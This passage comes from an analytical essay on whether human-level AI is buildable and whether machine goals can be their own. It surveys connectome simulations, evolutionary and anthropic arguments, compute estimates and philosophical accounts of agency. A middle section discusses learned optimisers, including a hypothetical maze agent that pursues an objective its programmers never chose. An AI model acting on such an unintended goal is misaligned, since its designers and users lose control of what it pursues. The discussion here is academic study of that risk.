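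Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a model of a female fly's whole central nervous system into a simulated body. The model has 172,433 cells, including 6,404 that the map labels as something other than neurons. They kept the settings from the earlier fly model and did not train the network. One fixed rule turned smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies, each with different starting conditions, searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odour.

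| Condition | Share of odour sources reached |
|---|---|
| Wiring as mapped | 95% |
| Each neuron's connections kept in number and sign, but with shuffled partners | 18% |
| Mushroom body (a centre for learning about smells) disabled | 11% |
| Random walk at the fly's speed | 7% |
| The fly's own leg commands replayed with its senses off | 2% |

The fly's wiring clearly matters, and so does the constant feedback from its senses. The researchers also added a learning rule like the living fly's, in which dopamine weakens certain outputs of the mushroom body, and the simulated fly came to avoid an odour it had previously approached. No one has come closer to showing that a copied nervous system inherits what the animal seeks. This still falls some way short of a goal, since the researchers themselves had decided that the mushroom body's output should influence turning, although simulated flies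 with shuffled wiring had the same rule and mostly failed.

Other results from the model show gaps in the map. The researchers tested 15 pathways with known functions, and only seven fully met criteria set in advance. The signal for an escape jump did not reach the relevant muscle neuron until the researchers added an electrical connection by hand. Smells activated about 68 per cent of the cells that should encode them, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Learning became specific to an odour only after the researchers greatly weakened one class of synapse.

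Realistic movement alone would have proved very little. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected the wiring of a roundworm, an animal with about 300 neurons and no legs, to a simulated fly's body. They trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the simulated body walked very much like a fly. Minnick and colleagues avoided this problem by training nothing and by testing shuffled wiring under the same rules.

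Public claims have often gone further than the science. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. Eon planned to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked how the model could control a body when it seemed to have no nerve cord, and Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "very much a work-in-progress". After the male fly's map came out in September, people posted videos of its brain apparently playing the video game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explained that the system had overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input.

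Simulations can be far larger than maps of real brains if researchers use statistical rules to fill in the wiring. In 2025 a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a mouse's whole cortex at rest. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* says the model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, whereas the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain at the time contained about 120,000 neurons. Anton Arkhipov, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that running such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate". Other groups have run very simplified networks at close to the scale of the human brain, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues say the models are limited most by a lack of data.

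Brain maps are getting cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for human proofreading. An Asimov Press essay now gives about five years and $100 million as a realistic estimate, thanks to better microscopy and automated tracing, and predicts the first human brain emulation within the next few decades. Chalmers's argument does not need emulation that soon, since he allowed centuries. The forecast also depends on which biological details an emulation can leave out, which cannot be learned from cheaper maps alone. Zanichelli and colleagues propose to investigate this in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can still compare most of a model with the living animal.

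## What the evolution of human intelligence says about how hard it is to build

Chalmers's second argument for AI is based on evolution rather than on copying a human brain. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically, and he reasons that if evolution can do this, people can probably do it too before long. Moravec made much the same argument in the 1970s. Natural selection has no foresight and keeps whichever random changes help animals leave descendants. If such a process can produce general intelligence, the task may not be too hard for engineers, who can plan. The argument bears on the buildability claim because it uses the way human intelligence came about, whereas the comparison with flight needs only the existence of a natural example.

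### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions, which share their first two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that it doesn't take extraordinary luck.

The argument from problem difficulty adds that if a task is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers, who will therefore probably complete it before long. The argument does not specify what method they would use.

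According to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers could use a genetic algorithm to breed an intelligent program without understanding how it worked. A genetic algorithm makes random changes to a population of candidate solutions, keeps the best ones and repeats the process. The argument's extra premise is that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, within a human timescale, as much selection as took place in our evolutionary past.

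It is plausible that engineers can build what evolution produced, but the claim needs support. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman lists fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilisation. He treats the difficulty evolution faced as an upper limit on the difficulty for engineers, since people can use theory and foresight while natural selection relies on small random changes. But natural selection also had enormous populations, hundreds of millions of years and a ready-made real world in which to test every animal. Shulman and Bostrom point out that any optimism about engineers has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone optimistic enough to expect engineers to succeed even at tasks that were extremely hard for evolution would not need the argument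 at all.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

The premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce seems safe, because things that happen are not usually wildly improbable. Shulman and Bostrom test it with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In Hard Intelligence, there is no smooth path, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life.

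In both scenarios, every civilisation that investigates its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, because planets where it didn't evolve have nobody to investigate. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only those in a position to observe can collect it.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. In one thought experiment, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. A woman who knows this finds that her room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

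Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the people who actually exist. Everybody is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 per cent of people are if it landed tails, so her room number favours heads by 100 to 1.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that many people exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so she should favour tails by 100 to 1 before she looks at her room number. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, which leaves her with even odds.

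Shulman gives an example that makes SIA more intuitive. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the telephone directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. If your phone rings, the coin probably landed tails. SIA treats existing as something like getting the call. A critic can reply that there is no comparable list of possible people from which some are picked to exist.

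For the evolution of intelligence, the difference between the two assumptions is enormous. Take the reference class for SSA, the group from which people should regard themselves as a random pick, to be all intelligent beings that evolved. All of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, whichever scenario is true:

SSA: likelihood ratio = 1 ÷ 1 = 1

Human existence is then no evidence for or against Hard Intelligence. This assumes a universe large enough for intelligence to evolve somewhere even if Hard Intelligence is true, which would take vastly more planets than astronomers can observe. Some cosmological theories allow a universe that large, or an infinite one. In a small universe, the existence of any observers at all would be strong evidence against Hard Intelligence.

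Under SIA, what matters is the number of observers in our situation, and Non-hard Intelligence predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many:

SIA: likelihood ratio ≈ 10¹⁰⁰⁰

Even if other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as its rival, the final odds would still be about 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1 against it. But SIA favours the level of difficulty that produces the most observers who see what we see, which is not the easiest level possible. If intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilisations would find themselves, as we do, on a planet 4.5 billion years old with no visible neighbours.

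The self-indication assumption (SIA) is an unwise basis for claiming that general AI can be built. It settles that question almost regardless of what biologists discover, and it leads to equally drastic conclusions on other questions. For example, someone who thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like her must become certain that it does after applying SIA. Shulman and Bostrom take both SIA and the self-sampling assumption (SSA) seriously, but the details of evolutionary history matter much only under SSA.

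### Crows and octopuses

SSA cancels evidence only from things that observers needed in order to exist. Humans didn't need bats to echolocate. If one theory predicts echolocation on every planet like ours and another predicts it on only 1 per cent of them, finding it on Earth favours the first theory by 100 to 1. The same reasoning applies to intelligence that evolved outside the human line.

Clever animals on other branches of the family tree are evidence that complex learning is not exceptionally hard to evolve from a simple nervous system, because the selection effect does not require an observer to find them. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. The human line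 separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago. A crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

Human intelligence could still have depended on extraordinary luck, either before the lineages of humans, crows and octopuses split or in the step from animal to human intelligence. Their wormlike common ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps also some inconspicuous feature that made its nervous system easy to enlarge. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved many times with very different structures but all use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. Crows and octopuses do not do science, and their brains may work in a way that cannot extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program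 can beat any person at chess without being a step towards general intelligence.

The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is only weak evidence that the last stretch of evolution to that level was hard. Humans occupy the niche of dominant tool-user and may have helped drive Neanderthals extinct. If the first such species usually prevents another, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even if the last stretch is easy.

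### What the timing of evolution shows

Humans appeared about four fifths of the way through the period in which the Earth can support life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this timing is a suspicious coincidence. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers has no obvious connection with the Sun's lifetime, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. Carter concluded that it is much longer, so most similar planets stop being habitable before intelligence evolves, and it evolved here only through great luck.

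His explanation involves "hard steps", improbable events that must happen in sequence and that would each typically take longer than the planet has. If a single hard step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, the chance that it has happened by time t is proportional to t. For n such steps in sequence it is proportional to tⁿ. Among the planets that complete every step within their habitable period T, the share that have finished by time t is therefore:

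(t ÷ T)ⁿ

With t ÷ T at about 0.8, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as the Earth did is 80 per cent for one hard step, 51 per cent for three and 21 per cent for seven. The share falls to about 1 per cent for 20 steps and 2 in 10 billion for 100. So the timing makes a long series of hard steps very unlikely.

We can learn almost nothing about how improbable each step toward human intelligence was from how long it took. In an example from the economist Robin Hanson, people have one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear only from those who succeed. The locks would typically take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the successful attempts, the three hardest take about the same time, perhaps a quarter to a third of an hour each, because anyone who took much longer failed. If the 100-hour lock were replaced with a million-year lock, the times in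 the successful attempts would barely change. Similarly, a planet's history could look ordinary even if it included a step with a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of happening.

The model does limit where the hard steps could be. On planets where all of them occur, they are spaced roughly evenly across the available time. If there were seven and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that another hard step occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is under 1 per cent. That is encouraging for engineers, who do not have to reinvent cells or photosynthesis and can ignore any luck that these involved. But even one hard step between apes and people would make the evolutionary argument fail.

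Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, question whether there were any hard steps. They take the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists usually infer that these were improbable because each seems to have happened only once. The paper offers other explanations:

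- Later extinctions may have erased the other cases. The ancestor of plants and algae acquired photosynthesis by absorbing a bacterium, which biologists long thought had happened only once. They then found that an amoeba had done something similar about 100 million years ago. It has three known living species, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants, and if it had died out a billion years ago nobody would know about it.
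- The first species to acquire an ability may fill the available niche and shut out later ones.
- A successful form of life may destroy the conditions in which it arose. Oxygen from photosynthesis removed the kind of atmosphere in which life began.

Mills and colleagues also explain why humans arrived so late. The air contained almost no oxygen for about the first half of the Earth's history, and oxygen settled near its present level only about 400 million years ago. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of the present level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. By that standard, the Earth has been fit for humans for only the last 9 per cent of its history, so Carter started counting far too early.

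If large-brained land animals had to wait for oxygen, they have had about 0.4 billion years of a window that will last about 1.5 billion. The same formula then gives a 27 per cent chance of completing one hard step this early in the window, 7 per cent for two and 2 per cent for three. Several hard steps therefore look unlikely in the evolution of advanced brains, the part of evolution most relevant to AI, though one remains quite possible.

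Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If the rise of oxygen was itself a fluke, their account still depends on luck, but in geology rather than biology. *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, defends a model with roughly three to nine hard steps as a reasonable explanation of most of the facts about timing, and allows for fewer if some of the time was spent waiting for the right conditions. Mills and colleagues expect oxygen-rich atmospheres to be common on older Earth-like planets if there were no hard steps, so telescopes may eventually help settle the question. For engineers, whether brains needed a lucky break matters more than which side is right about cells and oxygen, and neither side has direct evidence about whether brains did.

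### How much computing it would take to repeat evolution

Even if intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, the argument from evolutionary algorithms works only if engineers have enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much they need by counting neurons, because they think engineers can skip everything in evolution before nervous systems appeared. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each had the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is more than most insects have, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons. Multiplying by ten to cover all other animals gives 10²⁵.

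The next input is the cost of simulating a neuron, which depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations for each second of a neuron's activity. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes about 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds three or four more zeros, while modelling groups of neurons together removes two or three from the simple figure. Finally, a run that fits a billion years of evolution into one year has to go a billion times faster than life:

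speed needed = 10²⁵ neurons × operations per neuron per second × 10⁹

Shulman and Bostrom give the result as between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The top of the range follows from their inputs but the bottom does not. Even at one operation per neuron per second, the product is 10³⁴, a thousand times their lower figure. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, which gives these totals:

| Model of the neuron | Operations per neuron per second | Speed needed for a one-year run (operations per second) | Total operations |
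|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
| Very simple | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many compartments | 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

The correction strengthens their conclusion that straightforwardly repeating evolution was out of reach even with another century of progress. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers became ten times faster about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching the original figure of 10³¹ would take about 100 years, and reaching the corrected figure of 10³⁴ would take about 120.

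Engineers could use far less computation than it would take to simulate evolution in full, because natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Much of the selection acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. It often selects against cleverness, because clever animals need more energy and a longer childhood. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and without such an estimate the argument from evolutionary algorithms supports few conclusions. They also left out the computation needed to simulate the animals' surroundings. A simple artificial environment might add little, but one accurate down to the smallest particle would be infeasible.

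AI development has used far less computation than repeating evolution would. Training a leading AI model takes very roughly 10²⁶ operations. The least demanding repetition of evolution in the table would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as many. Even the uncorrected lower figure, 3 × 10³⁸ operations, would be about three trillion times as many.

It would be wrong to conclude that engineers are trillions of times more efficient than evolution, because these models learn from text that people wrote, which took evolved brains and thousands of years of culture to produce. A model trained on a geometry book can learn theorems that people had to discover. Engineers also used their own evolved intelligence to design the models, and a figure for one model's training omits the experiments that taught them how to build it. The results also differ, since evolution produced animals that can feed and repair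 themselves as well as think.

Estimates of the computation needed to produce human intelligence depend enormously on whether they include evolution. At 1,000 operations per neuron per second, running a brain of 86 billion neurons from birth to age twenty would take about 5 × 10²² operations, far fewer than training a leading AI model. By the same measure, all the evolution that led to that brain took 3 × 10⁴⁴. An AI model starts without an evolved brain but learns from a library of human writing. The modest amount of computation used to train it is good evidence that people who have such a library can build intelligence with the computation available to them, but little evidence of how much they would need if they started from nothing.

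### A proof that learning human behaviour is intractable

Learning from human data is also the target of a mathematical argument against buildability. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that thinking is a form of computation but argue that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She has perfect data, in the form of pairs that match a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She needs only a program that does slightly better than chance, and only a reasonable probability of finding it:

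P(the program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ chance + ε(n)

Here n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. The theorem is that this problem is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. The time needed therefore becomes astronomical as situations become more complex. The result depends on the standard assumption that a large family of problems, called NP-hard, has no efficient solution.

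The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and promises that either a small, efficient program can predict every label correctly or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. She could apply it to the labelled strings, test the resulting program on fresh strings and repeat this several times. If her best program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if not, there would almost certainly be none. Her method would therefore solve an intractable puzzle efficiently, so she cannot have such a method.

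If such a program is so hard to find, how did human brains arise? Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a program with human-like behaviour exists and that running it may take little computation. Their theorem is about how much computation it takes to find that program from examples. This distinction explains how brains can work, but not how evolution found them.

Evolution had far more time than any engineer, but this does little to defend the theorem. If, for illustration, the resources needed doubled with every extra bit in the description of a situation, then 10¹⁵ times the resources would allow only about 50 more bits, and an ordinary photograph takes millions. A better defence is that natural selection never had to solve Dr Ingenia's problem of matching a set of examples of human behaviour, because whatever its survivors did became human behaviour. But this defence limits the theorem's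 reach, since engineers can also train a machine by rewarding success at real tasks, without requiring it to do them as a person would.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a more basic fault in the proof. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, but the labelled strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns as hard to detect as a good cipher. A method could therefore succeed on human behaviour and fail on these strings without contradiction. The theorem shows only that no efficient method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

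To show that the proof must contain an error, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. With no other changes, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify these photographs, which machines have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour, like photographs, has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow grammar. A learning method that suits this structure can do well on human behaviour while failing on arbitrary patterns, for the reason already given about the "no free lunch" theorem. So the claim that Dr Ingenia's advantages make her task easier than any real engineer's is also mistaken. Her data are better, but the proof requires her to handle patterns that no real engineer will meet.

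One could try to repair the proof by noting that people can follow almost any procedure with pencil and paper, including encryption, so some human behaviour would be as hard to predict as a cipher. Guerzhoy answers that the task may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key, failing to predict the message is not very interesting, since nobody else could predict it without the key either. He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn. A better proof of impossibility could still appear, but it would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

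van Rooij and colleagues anticipated that AI systems would continue to impress people. They call such systems "decoys" and predict that rigorous tests will always reveal how unlike people they are. Differences from human behaviour are certainly easy to find. But Dr Ingenia had only to beat chance by a small margin, and language models predict what people write far better than chance. A result about what happens as n grows without limit cannot exclude success at the sizes that matter in practice, and an AI that solves unfamiliar problems in an unhuman way would still be generally intelligent.

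### Working systems as evidence

Shulman's talk draws on two sources of evidence about AI. One is evolution, and the other is what engineers have achieved, a record that has grown greatly since he and Bostrom wrote their paper. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

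This record of engineering progress is free of the selection effect, because people would be here to observe it whether or not neural networks had learned to program. It also directly tests the weakest step in the argument from problem difficulty, which is the inference that engineers can build what evolution can produce. Anyone who believed in 2012 that broad competence needed a design as improbable as one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ should have expected engineers to fail, and they have not. For most of the abilities that current systems have, the claim that engineers can build them no longer depends on evidence from evolution.

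Humans are still evidence about abilities that machines lack. Where AI agents need far more examples than a child does, or lose track of a long, unfamiliar project, people show that a physical system can do better. They don't show that engineers will find out how, and the selection effect applies to these abilities as much as to intelligence as a whole. Human intelligence also evolved without text from an earlier intelligent species to learn from, while every language model has learned from human writing. Engineers have that writing, so they don't need to repeat what evolution did to build general intelligence.

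## Whether a machine's goals could be its own

An emulation of the office worker would keep her wish for a promotion, but the AI systems of 2026 are not copies of anybody, so the claim that they could have goals of their own needs a different argument. That argument depends on what having a goal requires. On functional accounts, a system has a goal if the goal explains or guides its choices, whatever the system is made of. On biological accounts, only systems that make and maintain themselves have goals, which excludes every existing computer. People have goals on both kinds of account, so we cannot tell from the human example alone which kind is right.

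### Goals as whatever guides a choice

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict what it will do by treating it as though it had them. An observer who takes this "intentional stance", as he called it, works out what the system wants and what it ought to believe in its situation, then expects it to act rationally. On this view, a thermostat turns on the heating because it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18. This correctly predicts what the thermostat will do, but a description of its switch would do so just as easily.

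The stance is far more useful with AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. Nobody could predict its next move by working through its calculations, but any chess player can predict that it will take an undefended queen unless the queen is bait. Similarly, someone who knows a hired worker has a report due on Friday can predict fairly well where she will be on Thursday afternoon.

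*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* mentions that critics have attacked Dennett for saying that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not. Even if they are, they can't choose whether the predictions they make with it come true, so whether a machine has goals isn't simply up to the observer. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that, in practice, the stance works only for observers who already know roughly what goals to expect. They know this about people and chess programs, but not about an unfamiliar neural network with a trillion adjustable numbers.

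Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, instead look at what happens inside a system. They call it an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. The same is true of a thermostat. AlphaZero is an optimiser, because it examines possible continuations of the game and favours those it rates as likely to lead to a win, even though its programmers wrote the search procedure.

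The worker presumably also qualifies when she compares ways of finishing her report on time. Ngo objects that nobody knows what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Hubinger and colleagues are themselves unsure whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a coherent objective.

Their most important point for the own-goals claim is that training could produce an optimiser whose objective nobody wrote. Training adjusts a network until it scores well on whatever the programmers decided to measure. If searching helps with the task, the result may be a network that searches, using any objective that happened to give good scores. In their example, an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red:

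objective the programmers reward = 1 for reaching a door, 0 otherwise

objective the agent may learn = 1 for reaching something red, 0 otherwise

Both objectives produce the same behaviour during training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent with the learned objective would navigate skilfully to the red objects. The example is hypothetical and the agent's goal is simple, but it shows that programmers can choose a design objective without choosing the goal that results.

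Ngo thinks this definition of an optimiser is too loose, because it also covers simple procedures that improve something one small step at a time. He describes agency by six traits, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. The thermostat, AlphaZero and the worker compare roughly as follows:

| Trait | Thermostat | AlphaZero | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness: understands that it is part of the world and affects it | No | No, it represents only the game | Yes |
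| Planning: considers many courses of action, including long ones | No | Yes, but only moves in a game | Yes, when she isn't acting from habit |
| Consequentialism: chooses by the value of the outcomes | No, it follows one rule | Yes | Partly, since she also keeps promises for their own sake |
| Scale: takes account of distant and long-term effects | No | Only to the end of the game | Yes, sometimes decades ahead |
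| Coherence: works as a whole towards one plan | Has no plan | Yes | Partly, since she would also like to go home |
| Flexibility: changes plans as circumstances change | Has no plan | Within the game | Yes |

AlphaZero plans better at chess than any person, but it isn't self-aware. Ngo thinks a language model could learn to answer questions that no human can, even if the model had none of the six traits, because he expects agency to develop only where training selects for it. He also expects companies to want to train for agency, since agents are more useful.

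Finishing the report is one of the worker's goals by all these tests, even though her manager assigned it. For a goal to be her own in the sense used here, it must also go beyond her current instructions, as her wish for a promotion does. AlphaZero meets that modest standard too, because it tries to win every game without anyone telling it to each time. A built system can therefore have a standing goal on a functional account. The only reason AlphaZero does not establish the own-goals claim is that it lacks general intelligence.

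### Goals as part of staying alive

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that all of this confuses imitated agency with real agency. His definition of general intelligence includes the ability to set and adjust one's own goals, so a machine without that ability would not be AGI by his definition, however capable it was. His claim that algorithms cannot have their own goals needs an argument, and he bases it on three differences between organisms and algorithms: organisms manufacture themselves, have no separation between hardware and software, and live in a world of ill-defined problems.

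Biologists call self-manufacture autopoiesis. In a living cell, metabolism makes proteins and the fatty molecules of the cell's membrane. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the chemistry inside the cell is right. The membrane maintains that chemistry by letting nutrients in and waste out, which requires working proteins. Each process depends on the others. Like a candle flame, the cell must constantly use energy to keep going, but the flame does not make its own wax.

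For Jaeger, this gives even a bacterium a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. He doesn't mean that the bacterium thinks or intends anything. A program has no such goal because it doesn't have to do anything to persist. Someone can store, delete and reload it indefinitely, and it will work as well as before.

Jaeger uses "embodiment" to mean more than having a body. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, but in a cell the two are inseparable. Enzymes read the DNA that encodes those same enzymes, and the new enzymes fold into shape by a physical process that the DNA does not encode. Jaeger argues that putting a program into a robot does not remove this difference, because someone else has to provide the sensors, the motors and the rules connecting them to the program, whereas an animal grows its own eyes and legs.

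His remaining difference uses a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a "small world", in which the rules define every legal move. Organisms live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and they have to work out what the problem is before they can solve it. Jaeger argues that algorithms cannot do this. An algorithm needs a defined set of possibilities to search, but defining that set requires knowing what is relevant, and finding that out takes another search, which needs its own set. He thinks organisms avoid this regress because things matter to them.

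Jaeger's own example weakens this last argument. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from toxins using inherited mechanisms, without working out what is relevant. Natural selection produced those mechanisms over many generations, and training might produce similar ones in a neural network. Jaeger could answer that sugar is good for the bacterium, while nothing is good or bad for the network. But that answer depends entirely on self-manufacture, so the difference between large and small worlds adds little to the argument.

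Some human goals are also hard to explain by self-manufacture. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives or other members of the species, and treats suicide as a peculiarly human exception that has to overcome an innate drive to survive. But a hunger striker's cause is surely her own goal, even though pursuing it is destroying her body, so a goal can be someone's own without serving self-maintenance. Jaeger can still hold that only a living thing could have come to care about a cause, but observing people cannot test this claim because all people are alive.

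He thinks that nothing like present computers could have its own goals, but he does not rule this out for every system people could build. He concedes that computer models can imitate self-producing processes, but thinks these imitations would always be incomplete and cut off from the physical world. If anyone does create AGI, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory.

### Engine blocks and coconuts

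Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman connect wanting more closely with intelligence in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present given its goals. A step, for example, affords climbing. An engine block can drive a car or serve as a tractor frame, a paperweight, a wine rack or a tool for cracking coconuts. Nobody could list all its uses in advance, and the fact that it can serve as a paperweight does not imply that it can crack a coconut.

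Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm can only draw conclusions from the objects and properties already defined for it, so it can recombine known uses but never discover a really new one. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut and has only an engine block. It might find out by moving at random that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this was useful and that pushing the block to the left was not. They think this is because algorithms cannot want anything, and without goals an algorithm has no reason to notice one property of an object over another.

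The difficulty is real for a planning program that works from a programmer's list of facts, but the argument is much less convincing for a neural network, which has no such list. Roli and colleagues reply that the training data and the objective still implicitly limit what a network can learn. They do, but a person's senses and education also limit what she can learn. A computer's arithmetic follows exact rules, but the computer does not have to reason about coconuts by strict deduction, just as an emulated brain would not have to.

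They also claim that an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, so nothing it does comes from its own internal history. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, answers that language models have plenty of internal history, in the connection strengths they learned in training and in the text of the current conversation. Two models with different training will respond differently to the same question, as two people would. This answers the claim about history, but not the claim that a living system also uses its history to rebuild itself.

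Roli and colleagues take more seriously the objection that perhaps no experiment could distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation. They respond that their theory explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves as well as their goal-directed behaviour. That is a good reason to use the theory in biology, but not to deny that whatever guides a machine's choices is a goal. A theory can explain goals and self-repair together in organisms without showing that goals never occur without self-repair.

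### Whether it matters who supplied the goal

Jaeger also has a simpler argument, which doesn't rely on biology and which many people find persuasive. Jaeger argues that programmers provide an algorithm's instructions, data and objective, so its goals always come from outside and it always acts on someone else's behalf. The red-door agent shows that programmers may not choose the goal, but they still choose the training that produces it.

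*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) makes a similar argument about activation. Calderonio imagines an automatic factory that builds a car whenever someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. He denies that the robots decided anything, because a person started the process and the robots could not refuse to carry it out. People respond to outside triggers too, but Calderonio points out that a person can stay in bed when her alarm rings, and would eventually act even without an alarm.

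A machine that needs someone to press a button is less independent, but that is little evidence about whose goals it has once it is running. A patient's plans are still her own after a doctor restarts her heart. Calderonio adds that even a machine that refused an instruction would only be following the will of whoever programmed it to refuse, which is again an argument about where its goals came from.

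People don't choose where their goals come from either. They inherit hunger and a desire for other people's approval, and they learn much of what else they want from parents, schools and neighbours. If a goal had to come entirely from a person to count as her own, nobody would have goals of their own.

Dennett illustrates this with someone who hibernates inside a giant robot in order to see the twenty-fifth century. The robot must protect the sleeper until 2401, which means finding energy, avoiding danger and perhaps forming alliances with other robots. Because the sleeper is unconscious, the robot must make its own plans. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission. Anyone who says that the robot's goals are really the sleeper's should say much the same about people, since natural selection shaped human bodies as vehicles for preserving genes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994)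 was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this comparison as too radical, because the biology behind it was not controversial.

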